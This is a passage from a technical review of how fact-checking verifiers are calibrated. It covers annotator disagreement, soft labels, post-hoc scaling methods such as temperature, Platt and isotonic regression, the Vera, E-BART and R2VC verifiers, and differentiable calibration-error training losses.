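Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, keep ECE but replace the majority label with the vote of one randomly drawn annotator, and average the ECE over 100 draws. On claims with a 60–40 split, about 60 percent of the drawn labels are "true," so a score of 0.60 is calibrated. They fitted the temperature of a larger RoBERTa model on half of 3,113 ChaosNLI items and tested it on the other half. ECE was 27.8 percent before scaling, 10.6 percent with a temperature fitted to majority labels and 3.2 percent with one fitted to vote shares. Fitting to a single random vote per item worked just as well, at 2.8 percent, because the temperature is one number estimated from all the items together.

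This version of ECE still averages over groups of claims. If half the claims have a vote share of 0.90 and half have 0.30, a verifier that scores every claim 0.60 has an ECE near 0, while its DistCE is 0.30 on every claim.

### Claims with a settled answer

Matching the vote is the wrong aim if the annotators are mistaken. Suppose 60 of 100 people call the claim "Sydney is the capital of Australia" true. A score of 0.60 has a DistCE of 0, but the score should be close to 0 because the capital is Canberra. *Don't Waste a Single Annotation* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2023) assumes that each item in its tasks has one true label, even where annotators disagree.

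On such claims, a vote is evidence about the answer, and its strength depends on the number of voters as well as the share. Suppose half of all claims are true and each annotator is right 70 percent of the time, independently of the others. After a 3–2 vote for "true," the probability that the claim is true is 0.70. After a 60–40 vote, the odds that it is true are more than 20 million to one, although the share is still 0.60. So if errors are independent and there are many voters, the majority label is a much better target than the vote share. If annotators share a misconception, as they might about Sydney, both targets are wrong.

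Factuality datasets contain both types of claim. Anyone who checks carefully can spot a wrong date, a swapped name or a figure that doesn't match the source, so disagreement about these errors comes from haste or ignorance. But annotators who know all the facts can still disagree about "The company is large" because they interpret "large" differently. A developer can use the vote share on such a claim to see how readers would interpret it. The vote share is also a reasonable target for contested claims, such as claims about whether a policy worked. However, it describes one group of annotators, and Baan and colleagues warn that a single set of votes can hide subgroups with different views.

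Partly supported claims are in between. If a document confirms that a minister resigned on Monday but gives no reason, annotators may disagree over "The minister resigned on Monday over the budget" because they differ on how much support is enough. Splitting the sentence into separate claims removes most of the disagreement, and a vote share is needed only if the verifier must score the whole sentence. When people are asked only what they prefer, there may be no fact to find beyond those preferences. For this reason, *Judging with Confidence* (2025) calibrates automatic judges to the distribution of human preferences.

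### Training on vote shares

If vote shares are the right target, it makes sense to train on them. Khurana, Nalisnick and colleagues (2024) did this for hate speech in *CROWD-CALIBRATOR*, using 41,832 posts with one to five annotators each. They trained one set of models on majority labels and another on smoothed vote shares, known as soft labels. The soft labels slightly improved ECE and the Brier score. On one of the two source datasets alone, ECE fell much more, from 10.63 to 3.73 percent.

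The models generally weren't less confident about posts that divided the annotators, as Khurana and colleagues had hoped they would be. The soft-label models were also worse at telling their own right answers from their wrong ones. When the researchers let the models skip posts to reach 95 percent accuracy, those trained on majority labels could answer 48 percent of posts and those trained on soft labels only 32 percent. With so few votes per post, each vote share is a noisy target, which may explain part of the result.

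Their alternative was a separate model that predicts the crowd's vote. The classifier abstains when its own probabilities are far from that prediction. On 312 ChaosNLI items, where the crowd model could learn from 100 votes per item, this method raised the AUROC from 0.67 to 0.76 for separating right answers from wrong ones. It brought no improvement on the original hate speech data.

Much of the benefit of soft labels may come from correcting overconfidence, which doesn't require vote shares. *Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (Bisharat, Skees and colleagues, 2026) separated this effect from the benefit of the vote shares themselves, using 9,553 Instagram comments, each rated for bullying severity by five annotators. The annotators were unanimous on only 4.1 percent. The table shows the squared distance between the model's probabilities and the vote shares after each step. Five votes are a small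 sample, so even perfect predictions of how the whole pool of annotators would split would score about 0.069.

| Step | Brier score against vote shares | Part of the possible improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on majority labels | 0.294 | 0% |
| Temperature scaling, fitted to majority labels | 0.182 | 50% |
| Larger adjustment, fitted to majority labels | 0.164 | 58% |
| 12-number adjustment, fitted to vote shares | 0.144 | 67% |
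| The same adjustment, after training on vote shares | 0.137 | 70% |

Temperature scaling, which fits a single number and used no vote shares, achieved half of the possible improvement, and training on vote shares then added 3 points. On a dataset of irony, temperature scaling achieved 63 percent of the possible improvement, and training on vote shares raised the total to 67 percent. On a dataset of abuse, the totals were 27 and 32 percent. As in Tao and colleagues' test, one vote per comment was enough to fit the adjustment.

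None of this revealed which comments were contested. When Bisharat and colleagues used the model's uncertainty to detect them, the AUROC was 0.54, barely better than guessing. *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (2026) reports a similarly weak relationship for six models on 498 requests that five people had rated for politeness. The correlation between a model's confidence and the spread of the ratings was never stronger than 0.14.

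Soft labels can improve calibration even when the test items have settled answers. Wu and colleagues trained classifiers on tweets about vaccines and on articles debunking COVID-19 disinformation, and built soft labels from annotators' choices and stated confidence. They tested on items where annotators were confident and, if there were several, agreed. Replacing hard labels with soft ones lowered ECE from 0.198 to 0.107 on the tweets and from 0.190 to 0.096 on the articles. But on the articles, label smoothing, which moves a fixed amount of probability off every hard label regardless of the annotators, also gave 0.096. Compared with smoothing, the annotators' information improved classification of the articles slightly but did not lower ECE further.

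The models in these experiments predicted labels such as stance, topic and severity, so the results are only indirect evidence about factuality verifiers. They suggest that a developer who wants calibrated vote shares should start by adjusting an existing model, but shouldn't expect the adjusted model to flag contested claims.

### Disagreement or ignorance

A score of 0.5 could mean that people disagree about a claim or that the verifier has too little information to assess it. *Interpreting Predictive Probabilities* (2024) raises this problem for language models in general. The difference matters when a developer can pay for more labels, since these reduce the uncertainty that comes from missing information but can't make people agree.

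Lail (2026), in *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, separates the two by treating a language model's prediction as a number of extra votes. Suppose the judge predicts that 60 percent of experts will say "true," and its past record makes the prediction worth five votes. It then counts as three votes for "true" and two for "false." If ten experts have voted and four said "true," the combined estimate is 7 out of 15, or 0.47. The total uncertainty about the next vote is the sum of two parts:

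$$H(m)=\mathbb{E}[H(p)]+I(y;p)$$

Here m is the combined estimate, p is the unknown split among all experts, and y is the next vote. E[H(p)] is the expected disagreement among experts. I(y; p) measures how much we would learn about p from the next vote, and it shrinks as votes accumulate.

Lail tested the method on 500 simulated three-sided dice. GPT-5.6-terra had to predict the results of 100 rolls from a description of the die. The estimate of ignorance correlated at 0.66 with the actual error and only 0.08 with how evenly the die's results were spread. The model's stated confidence was useless, averaging 91 out of 100 when the description contained no information and 15 when it nearly revealed the answer.

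The results on real disagreement are weaker. On ChaosNLI, Lail picked a tenth of the items for extra labels. Picking them by estimated ignorance removed 15.0 units of error, compared with 8.2 for total uncertainty, but picking the items with the fewest labels removed almost as much, 14.3. The judge's predictions were worth about five votes on nearly every item, so the estimates of ignorance depended mainly on the number of labels.

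### When the labels are wrong

Errors in human labels can make a calibrated verifier look miscalibrated. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, derive the size of the distortion for answers grouped by confidence, and the same formula applies to claims. If a share θ of the claims in a group is true, annotators will label as true a share

$$r=s\,\theta+a\,(1-\theta)$$

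where s is the probability that they accept a true claim and a the probability that they accept a false one. Suppose s is 0.95 and a is 0.10. Of the claims that a perfectly calibrated verifier scores at 0.90, annotators will label 86.5 percent true, and of those it scores at 0.10, they will label 18.5 percent true. If half the claims are in each group, the measured ECE is 0.06, though the real error is zero. A developer who adjusts the scores until ECE disappears will replace 0.90 with 0.865 and 0.10 with 0.185, and so make them worse.

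Solving the formula for θ gives θ = (r − a) / (s − a). A developer can estimate s and a by having experts recheck a sample of the labels. If these rates are unknown, one label per claim isn't enough to determine the true share. The correction also assumes that annotators make errors at the same rates in every confidence group, which is doubtful if the claims that confuse a verifier also confuse people. Choi and colleagues derive the correction but don't test it on data.

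Correcting a judge's measured error rates for annotator mistakes requires assuming that the judge and the annotators err independently. A verifier trained on the annotators' labels is likely to violate this assumption. If both accept the same myth, the verifier's mistake counts as correct, and ECE can be low because their errors match.

Random errors in labels can instead make a filter far too cautious. *IntroConformal* (2026) describes a filter for false claims in models' descriptions of images. The filter uses labeled claims to set a threshold that keeps the error rate below 10 percent. When the researchers flipped 15 percent of those labels at random, the error rate fell from 5.4 percent to under 0.1 percent, but the abstention rate rose from 25 percent to 77 percent. The researchers warn that a systematic bias in the labels could have the opposite effect by setting the threshold too low.

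## Adjusting scores after training: the Vera verifier

A developer with a set of labeled claims can calibrate a trained verifier by passing its scores through a short formula, without retraining it. In *VERA*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) did this for a verifier of commonsense statements. They used temperature scaling and chose the temperature that gave the lowest ECE. ECE was therefore an explicit target for Vera, but only in setting the temperature, not in training the model's roughly 5 billion parameters.

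### How Vera works

Vera takes a single sentence and returns a score between 0 and 1 without looking anything up. Liu and colleagues designed it for statements that everyday knowledge can settle, such as whether a marble sinks in mercury. Vera also returns scores for statements outside that scope, such as "Ljubljana is the capital of Slovenia."

Liu and colleagues built about 7 million training statements from existing resources. About 400,000 came from 19 sets of commonsense and school science questions. A program joined each multiple-choice question to each of its options, producing one true statement and one or more false ones. For nine of the datasets, a small language model also generated 50 answers per question, and the three least likely became extra false statements. The other 6 million or so came from two large collections of true statements. For each of these, a program made three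 false versions by swapping in a random subject. Some of the swapped statements may be true by accident, so Liu and colleagues trained on this noisier set first and then on the statements made from questions.

The model is the reading half of T5, an older language model, with a final layer that turns each statement into a raw output z. This can be any number, and the sigmoid function converts it to a score:

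$$s=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The training loss has three parts:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{binary}}+\mathcal{L}_{\text{choice}}+0.1\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{contrast}}$$

The binary part of the loss is the usual cross-entropy on true-or-false labels. The choice part compares statements made from the same question and trains the model to give the true one the highest raw output. The contrast part trains the model to make its internal representations of true statements similar to each other and different from those of false ones.

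Liu and colleagues weighted the binary part of the loss so that the one true statement from a question counted as much as all the false ones together. Because of this weighting, Vera's score can differ from the probability that a statement is true. For example, if Vera has learned nothing relevant to a four-option question, each statement has a 25 percent chance of being true, but a score of 0.50 minimizes the weighted loss.

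### Temperature scaling step by step

Early tests showed that Vera was overconfident, so Liu and colleagues divided its raw output by a temperature T, a positive number, before applying the sigmoid:

$$s=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z/T}}$$

A raw output of 3 normally gives a score of 0.95. With a temperature of 2, the raw output becomes 1.5 and the score becomes 0.82. The score for a raw output of −3 rises from 0.05 to 0.18. A temperature of 2 takes the square root of the odds, so 20 to 1 becomes about 4.5 to 1. Temperatures above 1 move every score toward 0.5, and temperatures below 1 move them away from it.

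Dividing the raw outputs by a positive number keeps them in the same order, so the ranking and AUROC don't change. It also keeps their signs the same. A score is above 0.5 only when its raw output is positive, so verdicts at that threshold don't change either.

The table applies a temperature of 2 to the 100 claims from the worked example of ECE.

| Original score | Raw output | Score at temperature 2 | Share true |
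|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 2.94 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.20 | −1.39 | 0.33 | 0.30 |

ECE falls from 0.12 to 0.017. No single temperature would reduce it to zero, because the first two groups need a temperature of about 2.1 and the third needs about 1.6.

To choose Vera's temperature, Liu and colleagues pooled the development sets of the question datasets they had trained on, about 61,000 statements, and searched for the value that gave the lowest ECE over ten bins. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes the same search and reports that it typically lowers a neural network's ECE from 8–10 percent to under 2 percent. Other researchers choose the temperature that minimizes cross-entropy. *When Models Know When They Do Not Know* (2026) found that this tends to lower ECE too.

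### How well calibrated Vera was

After scaling, Vera's ECE was at most 3 percent, both on familiar datasets, whose training questions were part of Vera's training data, and on unfamiliar ones. Liu and colleagues show the ECE before scaling only in plots, but they report that scaling improved calibration on familiar datasets, on unfamiliar ones with similar tasks and on unfamiliar ones with more distant tasks. Vera's accuracy on these three groups was 85.5, 81.7 and 83.4 percent, respectively. Vera beat Flan-T5, the best competing model of the time, by 4 to 6 points, but GPT-4 was already more accurate on some datasets, such as CREAK, where it reached 91 percent and Vera 85 percent.

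The result for familiar data makes Vera look slightly better calibrated than it is, because Liu and colleagues measured ECE on statements they had also used to choose the temperature. The unfamiliar datasets are a better test, and a low ECE was less predictable there. *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers* (2020) had found temperature scaling effective on familiar data but recommended label smoothing for unfamiliar data.

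However, Liu and colleagues write that they measured ECE on datasets of true-or-false questions. Only three of the unfamiliar datasets in the main test contain such questions. The largest has 1,448 statements, far fewer than the 10,000 or so that Roelofs and colleagues needed to detect an error of 2 percent. In all three, about half the statements are true, which suits Vera's weighted loss. The test doesn't show whether the scores are calibrated when most statements are false, as with the answer options in a four-way question.

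Vera did worse on statements that other language models had written, where its ECE was as high as 8 percent. In two of these three datasets, more than 70 percent of the statements were true. This imbalance may explain part of the error, since temperature scaling leaves a score of 0.50 unchanged however many of the statements with that score are true. Hugging Face's *Model Card for Vera* states that the score "can be interpreted as Vera's confidence that the statement is correct." The evidence for this is good only for sets of short commonsense statements in which about half the statements are true.

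### Other adjustments and the labels they need

Platt scaling can correct for the base rate. It multiplies the raw output by one fitted number and adds another:

$$s=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(az+b)}}$$

Suppose 80 percent of claims scored 0.90 are true, but only 20 percent of claims scored 0.40 are. Both scores are too high. A temperature above 1 would lower the first but raise the second, while Platt scaling with a = 1.07 and b = −0.95 corrects both. As long as a is positive, the ranking of claims stays the same, although verdicts based on a 0.5 threshold can change. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) fitted Platt scaling to 22 combinations of model and task, and a was positive every time.

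If the developer knows the new base rate, the second number doesn't have to come from labels. *PaperScorer* (2026), which predicts whether conferences will accept papers, adds a base-rate term to temperature scaling so that its probabilities are calibrated at the real acceptance rate. For example, if half the claims used for calibration were true but only 20 percent of new claims are, and nothing else has changed, a score of 0.82 should become 0.53.

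Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher score should never mean a lower probability. It sorts the labeled claims by score and fits the step function that never decreases and is closest to the labels in squared error. For example, if equal numbers of claims score 0.6 and 0.7, but 70 percent of the first group are true and only 50 percent of the second, it assigns both groups a probability of 0.60. Claims with different scores can therefore end up tied, but their order is never reversed.

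Histogram binning sorts labeled claims into bins by score and replaces every score in a bin with the share of that bin's labeled claims that are true. In the same example, it would turn 0.6 into 0.70 and 0.7 into 0.50, which reverses their order.

The minimum number of labels for each of these methods depends on how much error the developer will accept. The table shows how far chance alone would typically shift an adjusted score, calculated for claims like the 100 in the example.

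| Method | Fitted numbers | Typical error with 100 labels | Typical error with 1,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 1 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Platt scaling | 2 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| Histogram binning, ten equal-mass bins | 10 | 0.14 | 0.04 |

A few hundred labels are enough for temperature or Platt scaling, while histogram binning needs at least 1,000. Isotonic regression has no set number of steps and can fit noise when labels are scarce, so a common rule of thumb is to have 1,000 labels for it too. Temperature and Platt scaling each assume a fixed formula, and if the true relationship between score and frequency doesn't follow it, more labels won't correct the mismatch. Testing the result usually takes more labels than fitting it, and the test labels must be separate from those used for fitting.

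### Three other verifiers

Developers of other verifiers have used these methods to predict different things, so their ECEs aren't directly comparable.

*A Neural Model to Jointly Predict and Explain Truthfulness of Statements* (Brand, Roitero and colleagues, 2023) introduced E-BART shortly before Vera came out. E-BART reads a claim with evidence from Wikipedia, decides whether the evidence supports the claim, refutes it or is insufficient, and writes an explanation. Its confidence is the probability it gives its top-ranked label. *In Crowd Veritas* (Soprano, 2023) describes how the researchers fitted a temperature on 9,999 examples from the development set and tested it on the rest. ECE fell from 11.44 to 1.61 percent, and the largest gap between confidence and accuracy in any bin fell from 26.35 to 6.92 percentage points.

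E-BART's confidence fell from 0.987 to 0.851 for its correct verdict that a television producer had worked on a soap opera from 2000. It fell from 0.550 to 0.432 for its wrong verdict that Henry III took the throne at age two. With three labels, 0.432 can still be the highest probability. Each number is the probability that the verdict is right, not that the evidence supports the claim.

*R2VC* (Dixit and Pandey, 2026) calibrates a longer process. The system retrieves passages from Wikipedia, a language model writes 16 candidate verdicts, and a second model checks each one against the passages. A logistic regression then estimates the probability that a verdict is correct. This is Platt scaling with seven inputs instead of one, including the second model's score, the share of candidates that agree, and the length of the explanation. Dixit and Pandey fitted the regression on 10,000 examples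 from VitaminC, a dataset that pairs claims with slightly different versions of the same evidence.

On FEVER, a standard set of claims about Wikipedia articles, ECE was 0.0312 without the calibrator and 0.0125 with it. Accuracy also rose from 77.5 to 84.7 percent, which temperature scaling couldn't have achieved. R2VC uses the calibrated confidence to choose among candidates and changes its verdict to "uncertain" if the confidence is below 0.60, so the lower ECE comes partly from different verdicts.

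R2VC's ECE on VitaminC fell from 0.0227 to 0.0077, but this is weak evidence because Dixit and Pandey had trained the language model on all of VitaminC, including the test examples, and accuracy there was 99.78 percent. The reported Brier score of 0.073 is also inconsistent with that accuracy and ECE, which together imply a Brier score of at most about 0.012 for the same confidence values.

The chemistry verifier in *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* computes its score with a program rather than a model. The program extracts checkable claims, such as molecular formulas, from a language model's reasoning, looks them up in databases and returns the share that pass. The researchers used this share to predict whether the model's final claim was correct, which it was in 81 percent of cases. They fitted Platt scaling and isotonic regression on half of 968 items and tested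 them on the other half. Platt scaling lowered ECE from 0.111 to 0.060, and isotonic regression lowered it to 0.088. Platt scaling would be expected to do better with only 484 labels to fit, but with 484 items to test on, the difference could also be due to chance.

Platt scaling lowered the Brier score from 0.121 to 0.111. A constant score of 0.81 gives 0.154, so the verifier provides information about individual claims. But if a model's reasoning contains only one checkable claim, the score must be 0 or 1, and adjustment can only replace these with two other values. This happened in a test on physical constants, where a doubtful failed check got the same calibrated score as a clear failure.

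| Verifier | Adjustment | What the adjusted score predicts | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vera | Temperature scaling | The statement is true | Only in plots | At most 0.03 in the main test |
| E-BART | Temperature scaling | The verdict is right | 0.114 | 0.016 |
| R2VC, on FEVER | Logistic regression | The verdict is right | 0.031 | 0.013 |
| Chemistry verifier | Platt scaling | The model's final claim is correct | 0.111 | 0.060 |
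| Chemistry verifier | Isotonic regression | The model's final claim is correct | 0.111 | 0.088 |

### Claims with the same score

An adjustment that uses only the score must treat all claims with the same score alike. For example, it might give 0.80 to equal numbers of chemistry and history claims when 90 percent of the chemistry claims and 70 percent of the history claims are true. These errors cancel in ECE, and correcting the scores would require a separate adjustment for each subject.

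For the same reason, a global adjustment can't make a verifier better at telling true claims from false ones. *Re-Examining Calibration* (2022) tested temperature scaling on question answering using a second measure, MacroCE, which averages the distance between confidence and outcome separately for right and wrong answers, then averages the two results. Errors in opposite directions therefore can't cancel. For one system, temperature scaling lowered ECE from 48.2 to 2.7 percent, while MacroCE went from 44.2 to 44.4 percent. MacroCE is a very strict measure, since it reaches zero only when every right answer has a confidence of 1 and every wrong answer has a confidence of 0. Still, the result shows that the scores of individual answers had improved little.

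Temperature scaling can't remove contradictions either. Liu and colleagues warn that Vera is not very robust to paraphrases and negations. If Vera gives both a statement and its negation a probability above 0.5, both probabilities will stay above 0.5 at any temperature and add up to more than 1.

Bad evidence causes a similar problem. *Calibration of Machine Reading Systems at Scale* (2022) gives an example in which a verifier is highly confident about a FEVER claim even though the retrieved sentences are unrelated to it. The researchers included the search system's own confidence and fit a separate temperature to each part. R2VC's calibrator has even more information, but when Dixit and Pandey classified 250 of its errors by hand, retrieval failures were the most common type and had the highest confidence. Often the system had found the page of the wrong person or thing. Most of the calibrator's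 inputs measure how well the verdict fits the retrieved passages or the other candidates, so a verdict can score well on them even when the passages come from the wrong page.

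## Expected calibration error as a training loss

Vera's developers could minimize ECE by trial and error because they were choosing a single number. Training a model to have a low ECE means adjusting millions or billions of parameters at once, which requires gradient descent. This method calculates how a small change in each parameter would affect the loss, then moves every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers it. ECE's bins make it awkward to use this way, so between 2018 and 2023 researchers developed several smooth substitutes, mostly for image classifiers.

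### Why hard bins are a problem

For example, a batch might contain two true claims, A and B, with scores of 0.90 and 0.70, and two false claims, C and D, with scores of 0.51 and 0.20. One bin holds scores below 0.5 and the other holds the rest. In the upper bin, C's score is too high, which roughly offsets the scores of A and B being too low, so ECE is only 0.078. Lowering C's score to 0.49 is an improvement because C is false, but it moves C to the lower bin and raises ECE to 0.273.

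The gradient contains no information about such jumps. As long as no claim changes bins, the derivative of ECE with respect to a score depends only on whether the average score in its bin is too high or too low. At the start, the upper bin's average score is 0.70 and its share of true claims is 0.67, so a gradient step would lower the scores of A, B and C by the same amount, even though A and B are true.

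ECE is harder to train on for classifiers with several labels, because it also depends on how often the top label is right. This accuracy changes only when a different label comes out on top, so its derivative is zero almost everywhere. A verifier that estimates the probability that a claim is true avoids this problem, because the claim's truth doesn't depend on the model, so only the assignment of predictions to bins has to be made differentiable.

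### Soft bins

Karandikar, Cain and colleagues (2021), in *Soft Calibration Objectives for Neural Networks*, let every claim belong partly to every bin. A claim with score s belongs to bin j to the degree

$$u_j(s)=\frac{e^{-(s-\xi_j)^2/T}}{\sum_k e^{-(s-\xi_k)^2/T}}$$

where ξ_j is the center of the bin and T sets how soft the bins are. As T approaches zero, the bins become ordinary ones. The rest of the ECE formula stays the same, except that each claim counts toward a bin's size, average score and share of true claims in proportion to its membership.

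The table applies this to the four claims, with bin centers at 0.25 and 0.75 and T = 0.1. The last column shows the scores after one small step of gradient descent.

| Claim | True? | Score | Membership, lower bin | Membership, upper bin | Score after one step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| B | Yes | 0.70 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.70 |
| C | No | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
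| D | No | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.19 |

The lower bin now has an average score of 0.34, and its share of true claims is 9 percent. The upper bin has an average score of 0.73 and a share of 76 percent. Soft-binned ECE is 0.120 and no longer jumps when a score crosses the bin boundary, since lowering the score of C to 0.49 would change it only to 0.133. The gradient step reduces soft-binned ECE to 0.094.

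But that step changes the score of C the most, and it raises that score even though C is false. The upper bin's scores are slightly too low on average, and moving more of C into that bin helps to offset this. A loss that treats each claim separately, such as cross-entropy, would lower the score of C. For this reason, and because a constant score can have zero calibration error, researchers add a calibration loss to an ordinary loss instead of using the calibration loss alone.

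### Measures without bins

An earlier substitute compares claims in pairs. Kumar, Sarawagi and colleagues (2018), in *Trainable Calibration Measures for Neural Networks from Kernel Mean Embeddings*, called it maximum mean calibration error (MMCE). For a verifier, it is

$$\mathrm{MMCE}^2=\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i,j}(y_i-s_i)(y_j-s_j)\,e^{-|s_i-s_j|/0.4}$$

where s is a claim's score and y is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. A pair adds to the total if both scores are too high or both are too low, and reduces it if the errors have opposite signs. The exponential factor gives pairs with similar scores more weight. If five claims all score 0.8 and four are true, the errors cancel and MMCE is 0. If only two are true, MMCE is 0.4, the same as the gap between the score and the share of true claims.

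Yoon, Tee and colleagues (2023), in *ESD*, proposed the expected squared difference, which requires no choice of kernel width, bin number or softness. It takes each claim's score in turn as a cutoff and averages the differences between outcome and score for the other claims, counting those above the cutoff as zero:

$$D_i=\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{\substack{j\neq i\\ s_j\le s_i}}(y_j-s_j),\qquad \mathrm{ESD}=\underset{i}{\mathrm{mean}}\Bigl(D_i^2-\frac{V_i}{N-1}\Bigr)$$

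If the scores are calibrated, this average, D_i, should be close to zero at every cutoff. V_i is the variance of the terms in the average, and subtracting V_i/(N − 1) removes the part of D_i² that chance alone would produce. This approach is similar to the bin-free measures that Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues recommend.

### Weighting the two losses

The combined objective is

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{accuracy}}+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{calibration}}$$

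The accuracy loss is usually cross-entropy, and λ sets how much weight calibration gets. In the four-claim example, the combined gradient lowers C's score only if λ is below about 0.79.

A version by Popordanoska, Sayer and Blaschko (2022), in *A Consistent and Differentiable L_p Canonical Calibration Error Estimator*, is the closest in form to what a true-or-false verifier needs. It adds λ times the squared calibration error to the Brier score. Because the Brier score already consists of calibration error minus resolution plus a constant, the sum has the same minimum as

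$$\text{calibration error}-\frac{\text{resolution}}{1+\lambda}$$

A larger λ therefore reduces the reward for separating true claims from false ones. The verifier with scores of 0.95, 0.70 and 0.20 had a Brier score of 0.214, including 0.015 from miscalibration, while a constant score of 0.59 had 0.242. When λ exceeds about 1.9, the constant score has the lower combined loss. Correcting the three scores would give a lower loss than either at any λ, but gradient descent may not find that correction.

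Researchers choose λ by trying several values. Yoon and colleagues tried 14 values between 0.2 and 10 and kept the one with the lowest ECE among those that lowered validation accuracy by less than 1.5 percent. Accuracy fell steadily once λ passed a threshold that differed for each method and dataset. The kernel width in MMCE and the softness of soft bins need similar searches, and Yoon and colleagues found that both affected ECE considerably.

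### Small batches

Gradient descent estimates the loss from a small batch of examples at each step. Cross-entropy is an average over single claims, so its batch estimates are right on average. ECE depends on the share of true claims in each bin, which is hard to estimate from a small batch. If a batch of 128 claims fills 15 bins evenly, each bin holds eight or nine claims, and the estimate of a share that is really 0.70 will typically be off by about 0.16 by chance. Since ECE ignores the sign of each bin's gap between confidence and accuracy, these errors don't average out over many batches.

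Yoon and colleagues added ordinary, hard-binned ECE to cross-entropy loss on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 categories. Cross-entropy alone gave a test ECE of 22.4 percent. Adding ECE lowered this to 14.6 percent with batches of 512, but only to 18.1 percent with 256 and 21.0 percent with 128. ECE can therefore be trained on with hard bins, although earlier papers had suggested otherwise. The gradient within each bin is crude but somewhat useful if the batch is large.

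The substitutes work better with small batches. With expected squared difference, ECE on SNLI stayed between 0.98 and 1.11 percent for batch sizes from 64 to 512. Kumar and colleagues found that batches of about 100 were enough for MMCE, which slowed training by at most 10 percent. The bias of the estimator by Popordanoska and colleagues is inversely proportional to the batch size, or to its square with an additional correction.

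### When the model has memorized its labels

A large network can learn every label in its training set. Its scores on those examples then approach 0 or 1 and match the labels, so the training ECE is close to zero. There is almost nothing left for the calibration loss to reduce, even if the model is badly overconfident on new data.

Kumar and colleagues addressed this by giving right and wrong predictions equal total weight, because models make too few mistakes on their training data. On 20 Newsgroups, a set of forum posts sorted by topic, MMCE lowered ECE from 16.5 to 6.5 percent with the weights but only to 15.8 percent without them. However, the weighted measure is no longer zero for a calibrated model, unless the model is right exactly half the time. The weighting therefore adds a distortion that may not cancel the one it was meant to correct. It also can't help if the model makes no mistakes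 in training.

Holding back some training data for the calibration loss is more reliable. Karandikar and colleagues split the training set and alternated between minimizing cross-entropy on the larger part and the calibration loss on the smaller one. Their cross-entropy model for CIFAR-10 had an ECE of 0.05 percent on its training data and 2.66 percent on test data. Yoon and colleagues used the same procedure, holding back a tenth of the training data.

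Bohdal, Yang and Hospedales (2021), in *Meta-Calibration*, kept the calibration loss away from the model's parameters altogether. Their differentiable ECE uses soft bins and a smooth approximation of top-label accuracy. They used it to tune ω, the strength of label smoothing, in the formula

$$y_k^{\text{LS}}=y_k(1-\omega)+\frac{\omega}{K}$$

where y_k is the original label and K is the number of labels. With two labels and ω = 0.1, the targets become 0.95 and 0.05 instead of 1 and 0. Training alternates between two updates. One adjusts the model to lower cross-entropy on the smoothed labels, and the other adjusts ω to lower differentiable ECE on held-out data.

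| Training method | Test error, CIFAR-10 | ECE, CIFAR-10 | Test error, CIFAR-100 | ECE, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 5.0% | 4.2% | 22.9% | 8.8% |
| Cross-entropy plus differentiable ECE | 10.2% | 3.8% | 29.5% | 4.4% |
| Smoothing tuned with cross-entropy | 5.2% | 1.5% | 24.3% | 4.7% |
| Smoothing tuned with differentiable ECE | 5.2% | 1.4% | 24.0% | 3.4% |

Bohdal and colleagues found that adding differentiable ECE directly to the loss doubled the error rate on CIFAR-10 and barely improved calibration. Tuning label smoothing to reduce ECE on held-out data worked much better, but most of the improvement remained when they tuned it with held-out cross-entropy instead. Using held-out data therefore seems to have helped more than targeting ECE. The tuning also made training take two to four times as long.

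### Comparison with temperature scaling

All these experiments used models that are tiny by today's standards, so the numbers are mainly of historical interest. But the experiments do show whether a calibration loss adds anything to temperature scaling, which is far simpler. The table gives ECE in percent for the text tests. IMDB and SST contain movie reviews labeled by sentiment, and ANLI is a language inference dataset whose writers tried to fool existing models.

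| Test | Calibration loss | Cross-entropy | Temperature scaling only | Calibration loss only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB (Kumar) | MMCE | 4.9 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| SST (Kumar) | MMCE | 7.4 | 1.8 | 5.9 | 3.6 |
| 20 Newsgroups (Kumar) | MMCE | 16.5 | 15.8 | 6.5 | 6.2 |
| 20 Newsgroups (Bohdal) | Differentiable ECE, one smoothing value | 17.0 | 2.9 | 3.3 | 3.4 |
| SST (Bohdal) | Differentiable ECE, one smoothing value | 5.2 | 2.9 | 4.7 | 4.3 |
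| SNLI (Yoon) | Soft-binned ECE | 4.2 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| SNLI (Yoon) | Expected squared difference | 4.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| ANLI (Yoon) | Soft-binned ECE | 35.9 | 4.2 | 33.9 | 4.0 |
| ANLI (Yoon) | Expected squared difference | 35.9 | 4.2 | 28.8 | 3.5 |

Every calibration loss improved on plain cross-entropy, but in six of the nine rows temperature scaling alone did better than the calibration loss alone. The largest improvement over temperature scaling, on 20 Newsgroups, is doubtful. Kumar and colleagues found that temperature scaling hardly helped there and left the model underconfident, but when Bohdal and colleagues used the same type of network, temperature scaling lowered its ECE from 17.0 to 2.9 percent. In their experiments, MMCE lowered it only to 15.0 percent and slightly raised ECE on CIFAR-10. Bohdal and colleagues used a fixed λ of 2, while Kumar and colleagues chose λ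 by cross-validation, which may explain part of the difference.

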